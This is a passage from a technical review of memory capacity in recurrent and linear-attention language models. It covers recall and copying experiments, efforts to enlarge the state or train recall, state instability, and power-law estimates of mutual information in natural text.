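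Larger states usually come in larger models, so Lindqvist and Orvieto also held the state at each of the three sizes while varying the model's width from 32 to 512, its parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, and its number of heads from 1 to 16. Recall stayed close to S/32 in most versions. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some layouts with a few heads and very unequal key and value widths. Parameter count therefore had little effect on recall once the state size was fixed.

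With a vocabulary of 32,768, linear attention returned about one pair for every 36 numbers in its state. From this, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer with a state of 131,072 numbers, the size they used in their language models, could return about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet returned 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs, and linear attention returned 3,018.

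The formula for Mamba gives a similar answer. With ND set to all 131,072 numbers, N to the key width of 128 and the vocabulary to 32,000, it predicts an accuracy of 85% for a = 1 and 67% for a = 5/4. DeltaNet scored 84.0% and linear attention 73.7%. For the layer with 1,024 numbers, however, the formula predicts at most about 21 correct answers, while the trained models gave 32, possibly because training produces better vectors than random ones.

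### Less than half a bit per number

These models recall thousands of pairs, but they use their state very inefficiently. With 4,096 possible values, each answer contains 12 bits, so 32 answers contain 384 bits. The state has 1,024 numbers, so it holds about 0.4 bits of these answers per number. If each number has 16 bits, the counting argument would allow the state to hold 1,365 values.

The larger tests give almost the same efficiency. The table counts only correct answers, and its MQAR figures again assume that half of the vocabulary consists of values. The copying test in the last row is discussed below.

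| Test | State numbers per correct answer | Bits per answer | Bits per state number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, vocabulary 8,192 | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| MQAR, vocabulary 32,768 | 36 | 14 | 0.39 |
| MQAR, one large DeltaNet layer | 38 | 14 | 0.37 |
| Copying, one large linear attention layer | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |

The law of Koren and colleagues explains why the figure is low and why it hardly changes. At 50% accuracy, each pair takes up 2 ln V entries, where V is the vocabulary size, and its value contains nearly log₂ V bits. The ratio of log₂ V to 2 ln V is the same for any vocabulary. If only the correct half of the answers is counted, the law allows about a third of a bit per entry.

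These layers are therefore inefficient mainly because of how they read their state, which requires many spare entries to keep interference small. The state may contain more information about the pairs than this method can extract, just as the halving unit held its whole past in binary digits that a weighted sum could not read. Better training can bring a linear layer up to this level, but large gains beyond it would probably require a different way of writing or reading the state.

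### Copying, and channels that erase themselves

Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained single layers to copy. Each layer read a sequence of random tokens, then a marker, and then had to reproduce the sequence. At each step it received the correct previous tokens, so one mistake did not lead to others. They froze the state after the marker, so the test measured only what the layer had stored while reading.

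In small models with a vocabulary of 4,096, the number of correct tokens was about S/30, close to the MQAR result. At equal state size, six update rules came within about 6% of linear attention's total, although they kept different parts of the sequence. The three rules with a delta correction copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention was slightly more accurate at the beginning.

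At 131,072 state numbers, the rules no longer performed alike. Each layer had to copy 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000:

| Update rule | Decay | Accuracy | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 91.4% | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one factor per head | 88.0% | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention | one factor per head | 83.7% | 3,428 |
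| Gated linear attention | one factor per key channel | 66.8% | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one factor per key channel | 48.5% | 1,988 |

All six models have the same state size, so size can't explain the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto traced it to the gates. After training, the gates erased 31% of the key channels in gated linear attention and 44% in Kimi Delta Attention almost completely at every token. On average, only about 89 of the 128 channels in each head kept anything for long in gated linear attention, and about 72 in Kimi Delta Attention.

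If recall depends on the part of the state that lasts, we can estimate how many tokens these models should copy by scaling down the result for linear attention. The estimates are about 2,600 tokens for the first model and 2,100 for the second, close to the 2,738 and 1,988 that they copied. These estimates are rough, and each result comes from a single training run, but they suggest that the erased channels account for most of the loss in recall.

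Both models could in principle have avoided this by setting every decay factor to 1, which turns gated linear attention into plain linear attention and Kimi Delta Attention into DeltaNet. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet both copied about 90% of the tokens, but training did not lead to that setting. Forcing the factors to 1 after training reduced accuracy to 58.4% and 0.4%, because the other weights had adapted to the erasing channels. The gates give a layer useful control over what it forgets, but in these models the learned gates also wasted part of the state.

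The layers copied ordinary text more accurately than random tokens. Skill at predicting text does not explain the difference, because when the earlier copy was missing, models trained to copy text predicted only 8% to 12% of tokens correctly, compared with 21% to 26% for same-sized models trained on language.

### Why one Mamba recalled a single pair

In the experiments behind the "impossibility triangle", a larger state made no difference to Mamba. Zhou trained two-layer models on a vocabulary of 32 tokens and asked one question per sequence. A model passed at a given number of pairs if it answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. With sequences of 32 tokens, the results were:

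| Model | State numbers | Most pairs recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, state dimension 16 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Mamba, state dimension 64 | 8,192 | 1 |
| Linear attention | 2,048 | 3 |
| Gated linear attention | 2,048 | 9 |
| Transformer | grows with the input | 10 (the most tested) |

Three models with equally large states recalled one, three and nine pairs, and quadrupling the size of Mamba's state did not improve its recall. But the one-layer Mamba of Koren and colleagues, whose state also holds about 2,048 numbers, recalled all 16 of its pairs from a vocabulary four times as large.

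A score of exactly one pair may mean that a model stores values but cannot connect them to keys. Such a model can still answer when there is only one pair, because there is only one value to return. With two pairs it would be right about half the time and fail the 90% test, however large its state. Koren and colleagues saw this kind of guessing when they removed the convolution. Zhou's Mamba models may also have failed to learn to connect values to keys.

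Training may well be the reason. Both groups used about half a million sequences per model, but Koren and colleagues asked 16 questions in each, which gave their models up to 16 times as many graded answers. They also used a learning rate about 30 times as high and repeated the training with five random starts, while Zhou used one. Lindqvist and Orvieto, who trained for much longer still, found that different kinds of linear attention ended up with similar recall but reached it at very different speeds, so stopping training early would make the slower kinds look as if they had less capacity.

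Koren and colleagues also used separate tokens for keys and values, whereas in Zhou's task any of the 32 tokens can be either, and only a marker before each pair shows which token is the key. Extra filler made Zhou's task harder too. When the sequence length was doubled to 64 tokens, gated linear attention could recall four pairs but not eight. Training the same Mamba on this task with more questions and a higher learning rate would settle the matter, but nobody has done it. The results are weak evidence about how much Mamba's state can hold, and better evidence that a model can have a large state and never learn to use it.

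Zhou also mixed Mamba layers with softmax attention. A model with four Mamba layers recalled one pair. When one of those layers was replaced with attention, which can look up earlier tokens directly, the same amount of training was enough for the model to recall seven.

### Enlarging the state of a language model

Recall tasks train a model to do one thing, whereas a language model also has to learn everything else that helps predict text. Shen and colleagues tested whether a larger state still helps by training gated linear attention models with 340 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. They kept the number of parameters the same and enlarged the state by using fewer, wider heads:

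| Heads | Relative state size | Average recall score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 15.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 16 | 26.0 |

The first doubling of the state gained 6.4 points, and the last fourfold increase gained only 2. The models with larger states also predicted their training text better in general, so some of the gain may not be due to recall.

Training a model with a large state from the start takes a lot of compute, so Shen and colleagues' main method, StateX, enlarges the state after the model has been trained. They took two published models of about 1.3 billion parameters each and made the state four times as large in four of their layers. In gated linear attention, they merged the four heads of each chosen layer into one. In Mamba-2, they widened the keys from 128 numbers to 512, which added less than 1% to the parameter count. The total state grew by about half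 in both models.

Each enlarged model then trained on another 10 billion tokens, in stretches of 64,000 tokens. An unchanged copy received the same training, which makes this a fair test of the change:

| Test | Gated linear attention | Enlarged | Mamba-2 | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden fact in up to 64,000 tokens | 26.0% | 42.2% | 33.2% | 39.2% |
| Answering from texts of up to 2,000 tokens | 43.7% | 45.1% | 49.5% | 50.1% |
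| Learning a task from 16 examples in the text | 49.7% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |

The larger state helped a lot with recalling facts hidden in long texts, but only a little with answering questions about short texts. A short text contains less information to store, which may be why the added capacity helped less.

The enlarged models did better when Shen and colleagues reset the changed parts to random weights than when they kept the old ones. They suggest that the old weights had already settled into a solution that made little use of the added state. Enlarging many more layers lowered performance sharply, because 10 billion tokens were not enough to retrain them all. A larger state helped only to the extent that the model could learn to use it through further training.

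*Stuffed Mamba* measured capacity on ordinary text indirectly, by testing when models learn to forget. The researchers trained Mamba-2 models with different state sizes on texts of different lengths, then fed each model a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its prediction error never exceeded twice the maximum it reached within the training length. Models learned to forget only when the training texts reached a minimum length, which grew in proportion to state size.

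They argue that a model does not learn to forget if everything in its training texts fits into its state. If they are right, the state is full at the minimum length, and the amount of text it can hold grows linearly with its size, as in MQAR. But the models with larger states were also larger overall, so this test does not separate state size from model size as cleanly as the one by Lindqvist and Orvieto.

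The exponential growth described earlier, from the same study, was in how far back a model could find a five-digit passkey. After further training, a model with 370 million parameters found it almost every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. A passkey contains about 17 bits however long the surrounding text is, so this result measures how well a model retains one small item and does not mean that the information in the state grows exponentially.

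A model can also fail to retain a single item for reasons other than state size. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found that pretrained Mamba-2 models often miss a phone number in a long list, even when the question comes first and the model needs to remember only one entry.

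## When a recurrent language model forgets, is its state full?

When a recurrent language model forgets, its state is usually not full, at least in the cases researchers have examined most closely. These models lose details from texts of one or two thousand tokens, although their states have room for far more. Further training can teach a model to recall such texts without enlarging its state. The state's capacity still limits how much a model can remember, and some results look more like a shortage of room than others.

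### Copying text and looking up phone numbers

In early 2024, Jelassi and colleagues documented the deficit by training Transformers and a Mamba, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn the task as Mamba did. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and then had to copy longer ones. Mamba's share of perfect copies fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the best Transformer, which had a position encoding suited to copying, was nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

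They also gave the models a short run of letters and asked what followed it in a longer sequence. When the run came after the sequence, Mamba did badly on sequences longer than the 30 tokens it had trained on. When the run came first, Mamba was perfect at the longer lengths too, since it could ignore everything that didn't match.

The same weakness appeared in published language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia copied passages far more accurately than the largest Mamba and was better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

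Jelassi and colleagues blamed the fixed size of the state. To support this, they shuffled the words of the passages, which makes a text harder to compress. Both kinds of model got worse at copying, Mamba more so, and even the largest Mamba model never copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens correctly. But shuffling also makes a forgotten word harder to guess from its neighbours, so the drop may not come from a lack of room.

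The size of the state also makes it unlikely to be full here. A Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters, half the size of the largest one tested, has a state of 3.1 million numbers, or about 50 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying 300 tokens takes fewer than 5,000 bits. Trained linear attention is much less efficient, storing about one token for every 35 numbers, but even at that rate a single layer of that Mamba would hold roughly 1,900 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues noted that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages, and said the Transformer's architecture makes copying easier.

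### Where the gap lies in ordinary text

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for the deficit in ordinary language modelling. They trained a softmax Transformer and four linear attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. Each linear model has 20 layers, and each layer has a state of 131,072 numbers, which makes 2.6 million numbers in total.

They picked out the tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text, such as the surname when an unusual full name appears for the second time. These were only 1.7% of tokens. On all other tokens, the linear models' prediction loss was within 0.04 nats of the softmax model's. (Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm.) On tokens completing a rare pair that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, the linear models' loss was 0.33 to 0.56 nats higher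 than the softmax model's. DeltaNet's gap of 0.46 nats means it typically gave the right token about 63% as much probability as the softmax model did.

The difference was larger when the same word came before a rare word both times, giving the model an exact cue. For rare words that returned after 512 tokens or more, the linear models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse with this cue, compared with at most 0.20 nats worse when the preceding word was different.

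Standard question-answering tests can hide this, because their questions are usually worded differently from the text. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in a set of trivia documents with random words, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. When asked the original question, the softmax model produced the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) 14.4%. When given the four words just before the answer in the document, they produced it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time.

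These measurements show where linear models fall behind but not why. The longer ago a pair appeared, the longer the model has had to hold it and the more text it has read since, so distance and load increase together.

### The same state before and after copy training

The clearest evidence comes from a copying test on DeltaNet. The model received the same passage twice in a row and predicted each token of the second copy. Its input always contained the correct previous tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing.

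On a passage of 2,048 tokens, DeltaNet predicted 56% of the second copy correctly, against 95.4% for the softmax model. DeltaNet could predict about half the tokens of a passage it had never seen, so having read the text raised its accuracy by only about six percentage points. At 4,096 tokens the gain was almost nothing, and the softmax model fell to 33% as the copy ran past the longest text it had trained on.

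Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models further, on copying alone. DeltaNet reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size. More training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768, or about 25,000 correct tokens. The original model had therefore failed on a passage much shorter than a state of its size can hold.

Copy training changed the weights that write to the state as well as those that read from it, so the result doesn't show that the original model's state contained the passage. Before that training, DeltaNet may have stored the passage without being able to use it, or it may never have stored it properly. The experiment rules out a state that is too small, but it doesn't show which of these two failures occurred.

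Copy training also made DeltaNet a much worse language model, reducing its accuracy on passages without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. A practical remedy would have to teach recall without degrading the model's other abilities.

### Making recall count during ordinary training

Long-distance recall helps a model predict so few tokens that Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to strengthen the training signal for it. One, sentence repetition, copies stretches of text averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same training text. Copying about 10% of the text raised the share of tokens that complete a rare repeated pair from 1.7% to 2.86%.

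Loss reweighting gives more importance to tokens that the model predicts much better with the full text than with a recent stretch of at most 512 tokens. If p_full and p_short are the probabilities of the correct token in the two cases, its weight is

w = min(p_full / p_short, 5)

provided the ratio is above e, about 2.72, and the short stretch contains at least 128 earlier tokens. All other tokens have a weight of 1. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 counts four times, while one with 0.6 and 0.3 counts once. The rule can only amplify recall that has already begun to develop, because a distant clue that the model can't yet use makes no difference to the ratio.

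They applied both changes during the last 20% of training. Averaged over the four linear models, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2 points. In exchange, perplexity, averaged over two standard tests, rose by 2.0. The results for KDA and softmax attention were:

| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
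|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, ordinary | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, both changes in the last 20% | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both changes throughout | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax, ordinary | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both changes in the last 20% | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

KDA more than doubled its extraction accuracy with no increase in state size. Using the changes from the start of training raised accuracy further, and perplexity rose by almost the same amount as when they were introduced later. Smaller models of about 62 million parameters showed the same pattern. Repeating sentences throughout training improved their recall after an exact cue by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 points when the repetition came only in the last tenth of training. Ordinary prediction worsened equally in both cases.

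More repetition can make results worse. In the 340-million-parameter KDA, copying 58% of the text gave lower extraction accuracy and a much higher loss on ordinary text than copying 22%. Giving every rare repeated pair five times the weight raised extraction accuracy by only 2.6 points.

The softmax model also improved, so the size of the remaining gap depends on the comparison. The table shows the linear models' extra loss, in nats, on rare pairs that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier:

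| Model | Ordinary training, against ordinary softmax | Both changes, against ordinary softmax | Both changes, against softmax with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.46 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| Gated linear attention | +0.56 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.39 | −0.09 | +0.28 |
| KDA | +0.33 | −0.15 | +0.22 |

The new training closes the gap entirely when the softmax model keeps its ordinary training, but shrinks it by only about a third when both models receive the new training. The remaining gap could come from the limited state, from an update rule that makes recall harder to learn, or from too little recall training.

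### Right tokens, wrong answers

Better recall of single tokens did not always produce correct answers. Lindqvist and Orvieto hid numbers, identification codes and pairs of words in long texts and asked for them. Ordinary KDA predicted 91.9% of the answer tokens under teacher forcing, but when it wrote whole answers on its own, on a slightly wider set of tasks, it got 37.2% right. With both changes throughout training, the figures were 98.1% and 54.4%. Small error rates add up over a long answer. If each of 20 tokens has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole answer has a 36% chance of being right.

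A full state can't explain some of the other failures. After training with both changes, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at finding a number in 4,000 tokens of natural text fell from 72% to 4% with one form of the question but rose from 62% to 88% with another. KDA, with both changes throughout, found the number 99% of the time in texts of 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000, though a longer text should fill the state more. The state evidently kept the number in many of these cases, and the model's success depended on how the question led it to the answer.

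These models are small by current standards, and most of the comparisons use one training run per setting. The copying result is large enough to be credible despite these limits, but the exact ranking of the methods may be unreliable.

### Reading the prompt twice

Repeating the prompt can also improve recall, without changing the model. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, gave 16 published recurrent models a document and a question, then repeated both. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.0 percentage points over six tasks.

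They explain this by the model's limited memory. On the second reading, the model has already read the question, so it needs to keep only the relevant fact. To study this, they trained models to read two lists and name the item that appears in both. A model has to hold the first list while it reads the second, so the task is easier when the shorter list comes first. The order mattered more for models with smaller states, as expected if storage were the constraint.

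For the language models, storage is a less convincing explanation. The documents and questions came to at most about 1,000 tokens, well within the nominal capacity of these states. Transformers improved as well, although their cache retains every token. The three models in this comparison had 1.3 billion parameters and had trained on the same 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Prompt once | Prompt twice | Gain |
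|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8% | 57.8% | 10.0 |
| Mamba | 34.7% | 46.5% | 11.8 |
| Based | 40.3% | 51.8% | 11.5 |

Mamba's gain was only 1.8 points larger than the Transformer's, so most of the benefit probably has little to do with having a fixed-size state. A second reading also lets any model use the question when processing the document. The experiment shows that choosing what to keep is part of the difficulty, but not that the first reading filled the state.

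### Recall training from the start

In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) changed the training tasks for all of pretraining. Besides predicting the next token, their models had to copy passages, retrieve marked spans, fill in missing text and restore shuffled text to its original order. A small auxiliary network adjusted the mix of tasks during training. Some layers also read the prompt in both directions, using half of their state for each direction.

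The main model was Hawk, a gated recurrent network with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens. After brief further training on phone books, each model had to look up between 1 and 32 numbers in a book of 750 to 800 entries. With ordinary pretraining, Hawk did poorly even when asked for a single number, but with the new pretraining it found the number in each of 1,024 different books. A version that read only forwards also did far better than the ordinary one, so reading in both directions was not the main cause of the improvement.

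Accuracy fell as the models had to find more numbers, while the Transformers stayed accurate. If Hawk's state had held the entire book, finding 32 numbers instead of one should have been little harder, apart from the longer answer. The decline suggests that the state held only part of the book, though Blouir and colleagues did not test this by varying the state size. They suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model might match the Transformer.

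Reading in both directions mattered much more on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Ordinary Hawk's responses contained the correct answer 16.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% after adding the new tasks and 55.8% after also adding two-way reading. The same procedure raised the Transformer from 63.6% to 76.1%. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed.

Recall training can bring out unused ability, but its success depends on the details of the training and isn't yet reliable. A fixed mixture of the same tasks did not produce phone-book recall in a simpler recurrent network, even though that network also read in both directions. The first attempts to add the new tasks after ordinary pretraining also failed. Lindqvist and Orvieto succeeded late in training, but with milder changes that kept next-token prediction as the only task.

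### How much of the state is in use

A direct way to test whether a state is full is to measure how much of it the model uses. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) does this by writing a layer's outputs as weighted sums of its inputs. For any step, the weights that connect earlier inputs to the current and later outputs form a matrix, and the rank of that matrix is the effective state size. This is the smallest number of state entries that could carry the same influence from the past if the weights are fixed, and a lower bound on that number if they depend on the input.

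For instance, ten unconnected units with the same decay rate have an effective size of one, which is also their memory capacity. In practice, some directions are very weak but not exactly zero, so Parnichkun and colleagues use a smoother count. Two directions of equal strength count as 2, while two with strengths in a ratio of 99 to 1 count as about 1.06.

Small models trained on MQAR showed two kinds of failure. In state saturation, the effective size comes close to the nominal size and accuracy drops as the task gets harder. Only a larger state can fix this. It happened in models with just eight state numbers per channel. In state collapse, the state is large enough, but its effective size doesn't grow during training. Gated linear attention collapsed on lists of 128 pairs, while plain linear attention did not. Across all models and tasks, effective size per pair predicted accuracy much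 better than nominal size per pair.

Full states and unused states therefore both occur, at least on synthetic tasks. However, the measure counts directions and doesn't show whether they contain anything useful. Parnichkun and colleagues also applied it to four language models with a billion parameters each, at the markers that separate one text from the next. Softmax attention reduced its effective state most there, followed by gated linear attention, while plain linear attention did not reduce it at all. The models' ability to recall repeated word pairs followed almost the same order. To recall well in real text, a model seems to need to clear its state at the right moment as well as fill it.

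### Texts longer than those in training

Many recurrent models fail on texts longer than those they were trained on. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) examines this in Mamba and Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and in gated linear attention models trained on texts of 512. It argues that long texts produce states that never occurred in training, so the rest of the network has not learned to use them.

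The paper's remedy, State Passing, starts training sequences from the state left by earlier text instead of from a zero state. This exposes the model to the states that long texts produce without training it on long texts. Several recurrent designs could handle longer texts after this further training.

*Stuffed Mamba* offers a related explanation, arguing that Mamba-2 does not learn to forget if its training texts fit into its state. On a longer text, such a model keeps adding information until old and new content interfere. This comes closest to a state that is literally full, but it happens because the state was large relative to the training texts. Enlarging the state further would make the problem worse unless the training texts also became longer.

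### When the update damages the state

A state can also lose its usefulness through faulty arithmetic. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Gated DeltaNet-2, whose separate erase gate lets it read old content in one direction and remove it in another.

For example, suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the erase gate is 1 for the first entry and 0 for the second. The layer reads old content with (0.6, 0) but subtracts the result along the full key. If the state contains (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the key, the reading is 0.48. Subtracting 0.48 times the key leaves (0.512, −0.984), which is 11% longer than the original vector. KDA would read with the full key, get 0 and leave the state unchanged.

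Decay often cancels this growth, but the growth can also compound. A state that grows by 1% per token becomes about 21,000 times larger in 1,000 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 on texts of 64,000 tokens, 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs failed numerically. They replayed the text that had triggered one failure and saw the state overflow at token 52,736. Gated DeltaNet and KDA remained stable in the same replay.

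Well before the overflow, nearly all of the state's magnitude was in a single direction, so a matrix large enough to hold many associations was effectively one-dimensional. The training loss showed little sign of the problem, and one run finished normally even though an entry in its state had exceeded 10³⁶.

KDA+ solves the problem by reading and erasing in the same direction, which guarantees that erasing never enlarges the state. It also adds a separate path for writing new content. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens was 4.8% for Gated DeltaNet-2, 10.0% for KDA and 11.6% for KDA+. Gated DeltaNet-2 reached 10.8% when the only change was to restrict its erase gate enough to prevent growth, so stability probably accounts for most of the improvement. The scores are all low, and each comes from one training run, but the models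 had equally large states and differed in how well they preserved them.

### Telling the explanations apart

DeltaNet somewhat resembles the networks studied in 1994. Those networks had enough state for their tasks, but gradient descent rarely found the weights that would use it. Collins and colleagues later found much the same on small tasks. DeltaNet's state has room for a passage of 4,096 tokens, but ordinary training does little to make it retain one.

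The mechanism is different, though. A 1994 latch loses its training signal as the signal passes back through the time steps. DeltaNet's signal can survive that pass, but few tokens in ordinary text produce a useful one. That rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the softmax model learned to copy from the same text. Linear attention apparently needs more examples than softmax attention to learn to copy, as Mamba did in Jelassi and colleagues' copying test.

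The best evidence for a storage limit in language models is that larger states help even without special recall training. For example, a gated linear attention model whose state Shen and colleagues enlarged found hidden facts much more often than a copy with the original state and the same further training. But a larger state also reduces interference between stored items, which may make recall easier to learn, so the result fits either a storage limit or a failure of learning. The evidence favours a failure of learning for short texts, but storage may well become the tighter limit for long texts full of unpredictable detail.

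An experiment with larger models could test whether storage or learning is the limit by varying state size and recall training independently, with the parameter count held fixed. The test texts would keep the distance to the needed fact constant and vary only how many other facts the model has to remember. If storage is the limit, the number of facts a model can remember before its accuracy starts to fall should grow in proportion to its state size, and extra recall training should stop helping near that number. If learning is the limit, ordinarily trained models with different state sizes should fail at similar numbers of facts, and recall training should improve all of them without a larger state.

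Another useful test would be to freeze an ordinary language model after it has read a passage and train a separate decoder to reconstruct the passage from the model's state, as Koppula and colleagues did with single characters in LSTMs. If the decoder succeeds where the model fails, the model has kept the information without learning to retrieve it. If the decoder also fails, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing or just difficult to extract.

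## Does ordinary text need a state that grows with its length?

A perfect predictor of ordinary text probably needs a state that grows with the text. But the growth researchers have measured is slow, and the amounts are far below what current models can hold. The counting limits given earlier apply when a model must later reproduce random tokens, which real text rarely involves. The second half of a novel depends much more on the characters, plot and style of the first half than on its exact wording, so a model can discard most of the details and still predict it well on average. The model has to keep those details if someone may later ask about any of them.

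### How much the first half helps to predict the second

Split a text into a first half X and a second half Y. Their mutual information is the number of bits that knowing X saves when specifying Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the second half, meaning the average number of bits needed to specify it, and H(Y | X) is the same average for someone who already knows the first half. Three artificial texts of T tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192, show how differently this quantity can behave:

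| Text | Mutual information between the halves |
|---|---|
| Every token random and independent | 0 |
| One random token repeated throughout | 13 bits |
| A random first half, then an exact copy of it | 6.5 × T bits |

Only the copied text needs a state that grows with its length. The fully random text needs no state, because nothing in its first half helps to predict the second half.

Let X be the first half of a text and Y the second. By the counting argument, a state of b bits can carry at most b bits of information about Y, so a model that predicts Y as well as X allows needs a state at least as large as the mutual information, I(X; Y). *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) uses the same reasoning for hidden Markov models, where this information is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states.

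### The power law and the condition on state size

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated how this quantity grows in real text. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English texts, so they used those given by Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model. Their direct estimate is the number of bits the model needs to encode the second part of a text without the first part, minus the number it needs with it. A second estimate compares pairs of parts from the same text with pairs from different texts.

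On Wikipedia and on books published before 1919, both estimates grew roughly as a power of the text's length L, over thousands of tokens:

I ≈ A × L^β

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found exponents of about 0.57 to 0.76. At β = 0.7, doubling the text's length increases the mutual information by 62%. When Chen and colleagues split the texts into unequal parts, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, and the fitted curves imply about 2,000 bits of mutual information for a text of 4,096 tokens.

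They measured whole blocks of text because statistics on pairs of tokens can mislead. In text that repeats one random token, any two tokens share 13 bits of information, however far apart they are. This looks like a very strong long-range dependency, even though a model needs to remember only one token.

Their theorem then relates the mutual information that a model can capture to its state size S:

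I ≤ C × S + log V

Here C is a constant, such as the number of bits used to store each number, and V is the vocabulary size. The last term covers the current token, which the model reads directly. To capture all the mutual information at every length, the state must grow at least as fast as L^β. The key-value cache of a Transformer grows in proportion to L, which is faster than necessary. A fixed state does not grow, so designers would have to enlarge the model for longer texts. In their slides, Chen and colleagues conclude that neither design is optimal.

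The condition concerns growth rates, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular state becomes too small, but the estimates above allow a rough calculation. At the 0.4 bits per number typical of trained linear layers, the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B can return about 5 million bits. The steepest curve that Chen and colleagues fitted reaches 5 million bits at about 40 million tokens. That figure extrapolates far beyond their data, but it is so far above the lengths people use today that the power law alone gives little reason to expect a shortage at those lengths.

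### Hilberg's conjecture

The idea of a power law is much older. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text from up to about 100 preceding letters. He thought the uncertainty per letter would settle at a constant between 0.6 and 1.0 bits. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he saw that a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line and conjectured that the entropy of n characters grows in proportion to √n.

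Taken literally, this means that the uncertainty per letter eventually falls to zero, so that a long enough text becomes almost entirely predictable. A weaker version avoids that conclusion by adding a constant amount of new information, h, for each letter:

H(n) = hn + A n^β

The mutual information between the two halves of a text of length L is then

2H(L/2) − H(L) = A (2^{1−β} − 1) L^β

The terms containing h cancel, so the power law can hold for any value of h. Chen and colleagues tested this version.

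If the law held at all lengths, no model with a finite number of hidden states could generate English exactly, nor could any source described by a fixed number of parameters, because mutual information in such sources grows at most logarithmically with length. Shannon's data could not settle whether the law holds that far, since, as *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* notes, they support the formula only up to about 100 characters.

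Later researchers used compression programs to estimate the entropy of longer texts and got exponents of about 0.95. But *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that Lempel–Ziv compression, a common method, gives roughly a power law even for sources with a fixed number of parameters, where the true growth is logarithmic. A different code did distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law, and its estimates for natural language still followed a power law.

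### How far to trust the estimates

Language models predict text much better than compression programs do, but their estimates have errors too. The direct estimate is the difference between two entropies, and the model overestimates both. Chen and colleagues think the result is too high for short texts, because the second part may begin in mid-sentence while the model treats it as the start of a document. They think it is too low for long texts, because no model uses distant context perfectly. Both errors flatten the curve, so the true exponent may be higher.

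The measured curve also partly reflects the model's skill, since DeepSeek V3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B gave lower values than the 405B model on long texts.

The exponent for one author might also differ from the exponent for a whole library. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) describes random processes in which most of the mutual information comes from identifying which of many possible sources produced the text. In a mixed collection of books, the first half of a book reveals its period, author and subject, which all help predict the second half. A general-purpose model still has to store this information.

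Newer work has at least covered longer contexts. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that predictions for many kinds of text keep improving as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues tested contexts of up to about 100 KiB (roughly 100,000 characters) in 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, using four language models. The exponents were 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. Doubling the context improved prediction at every length they tested, but each doubling helped only about 80% as much as the one before.

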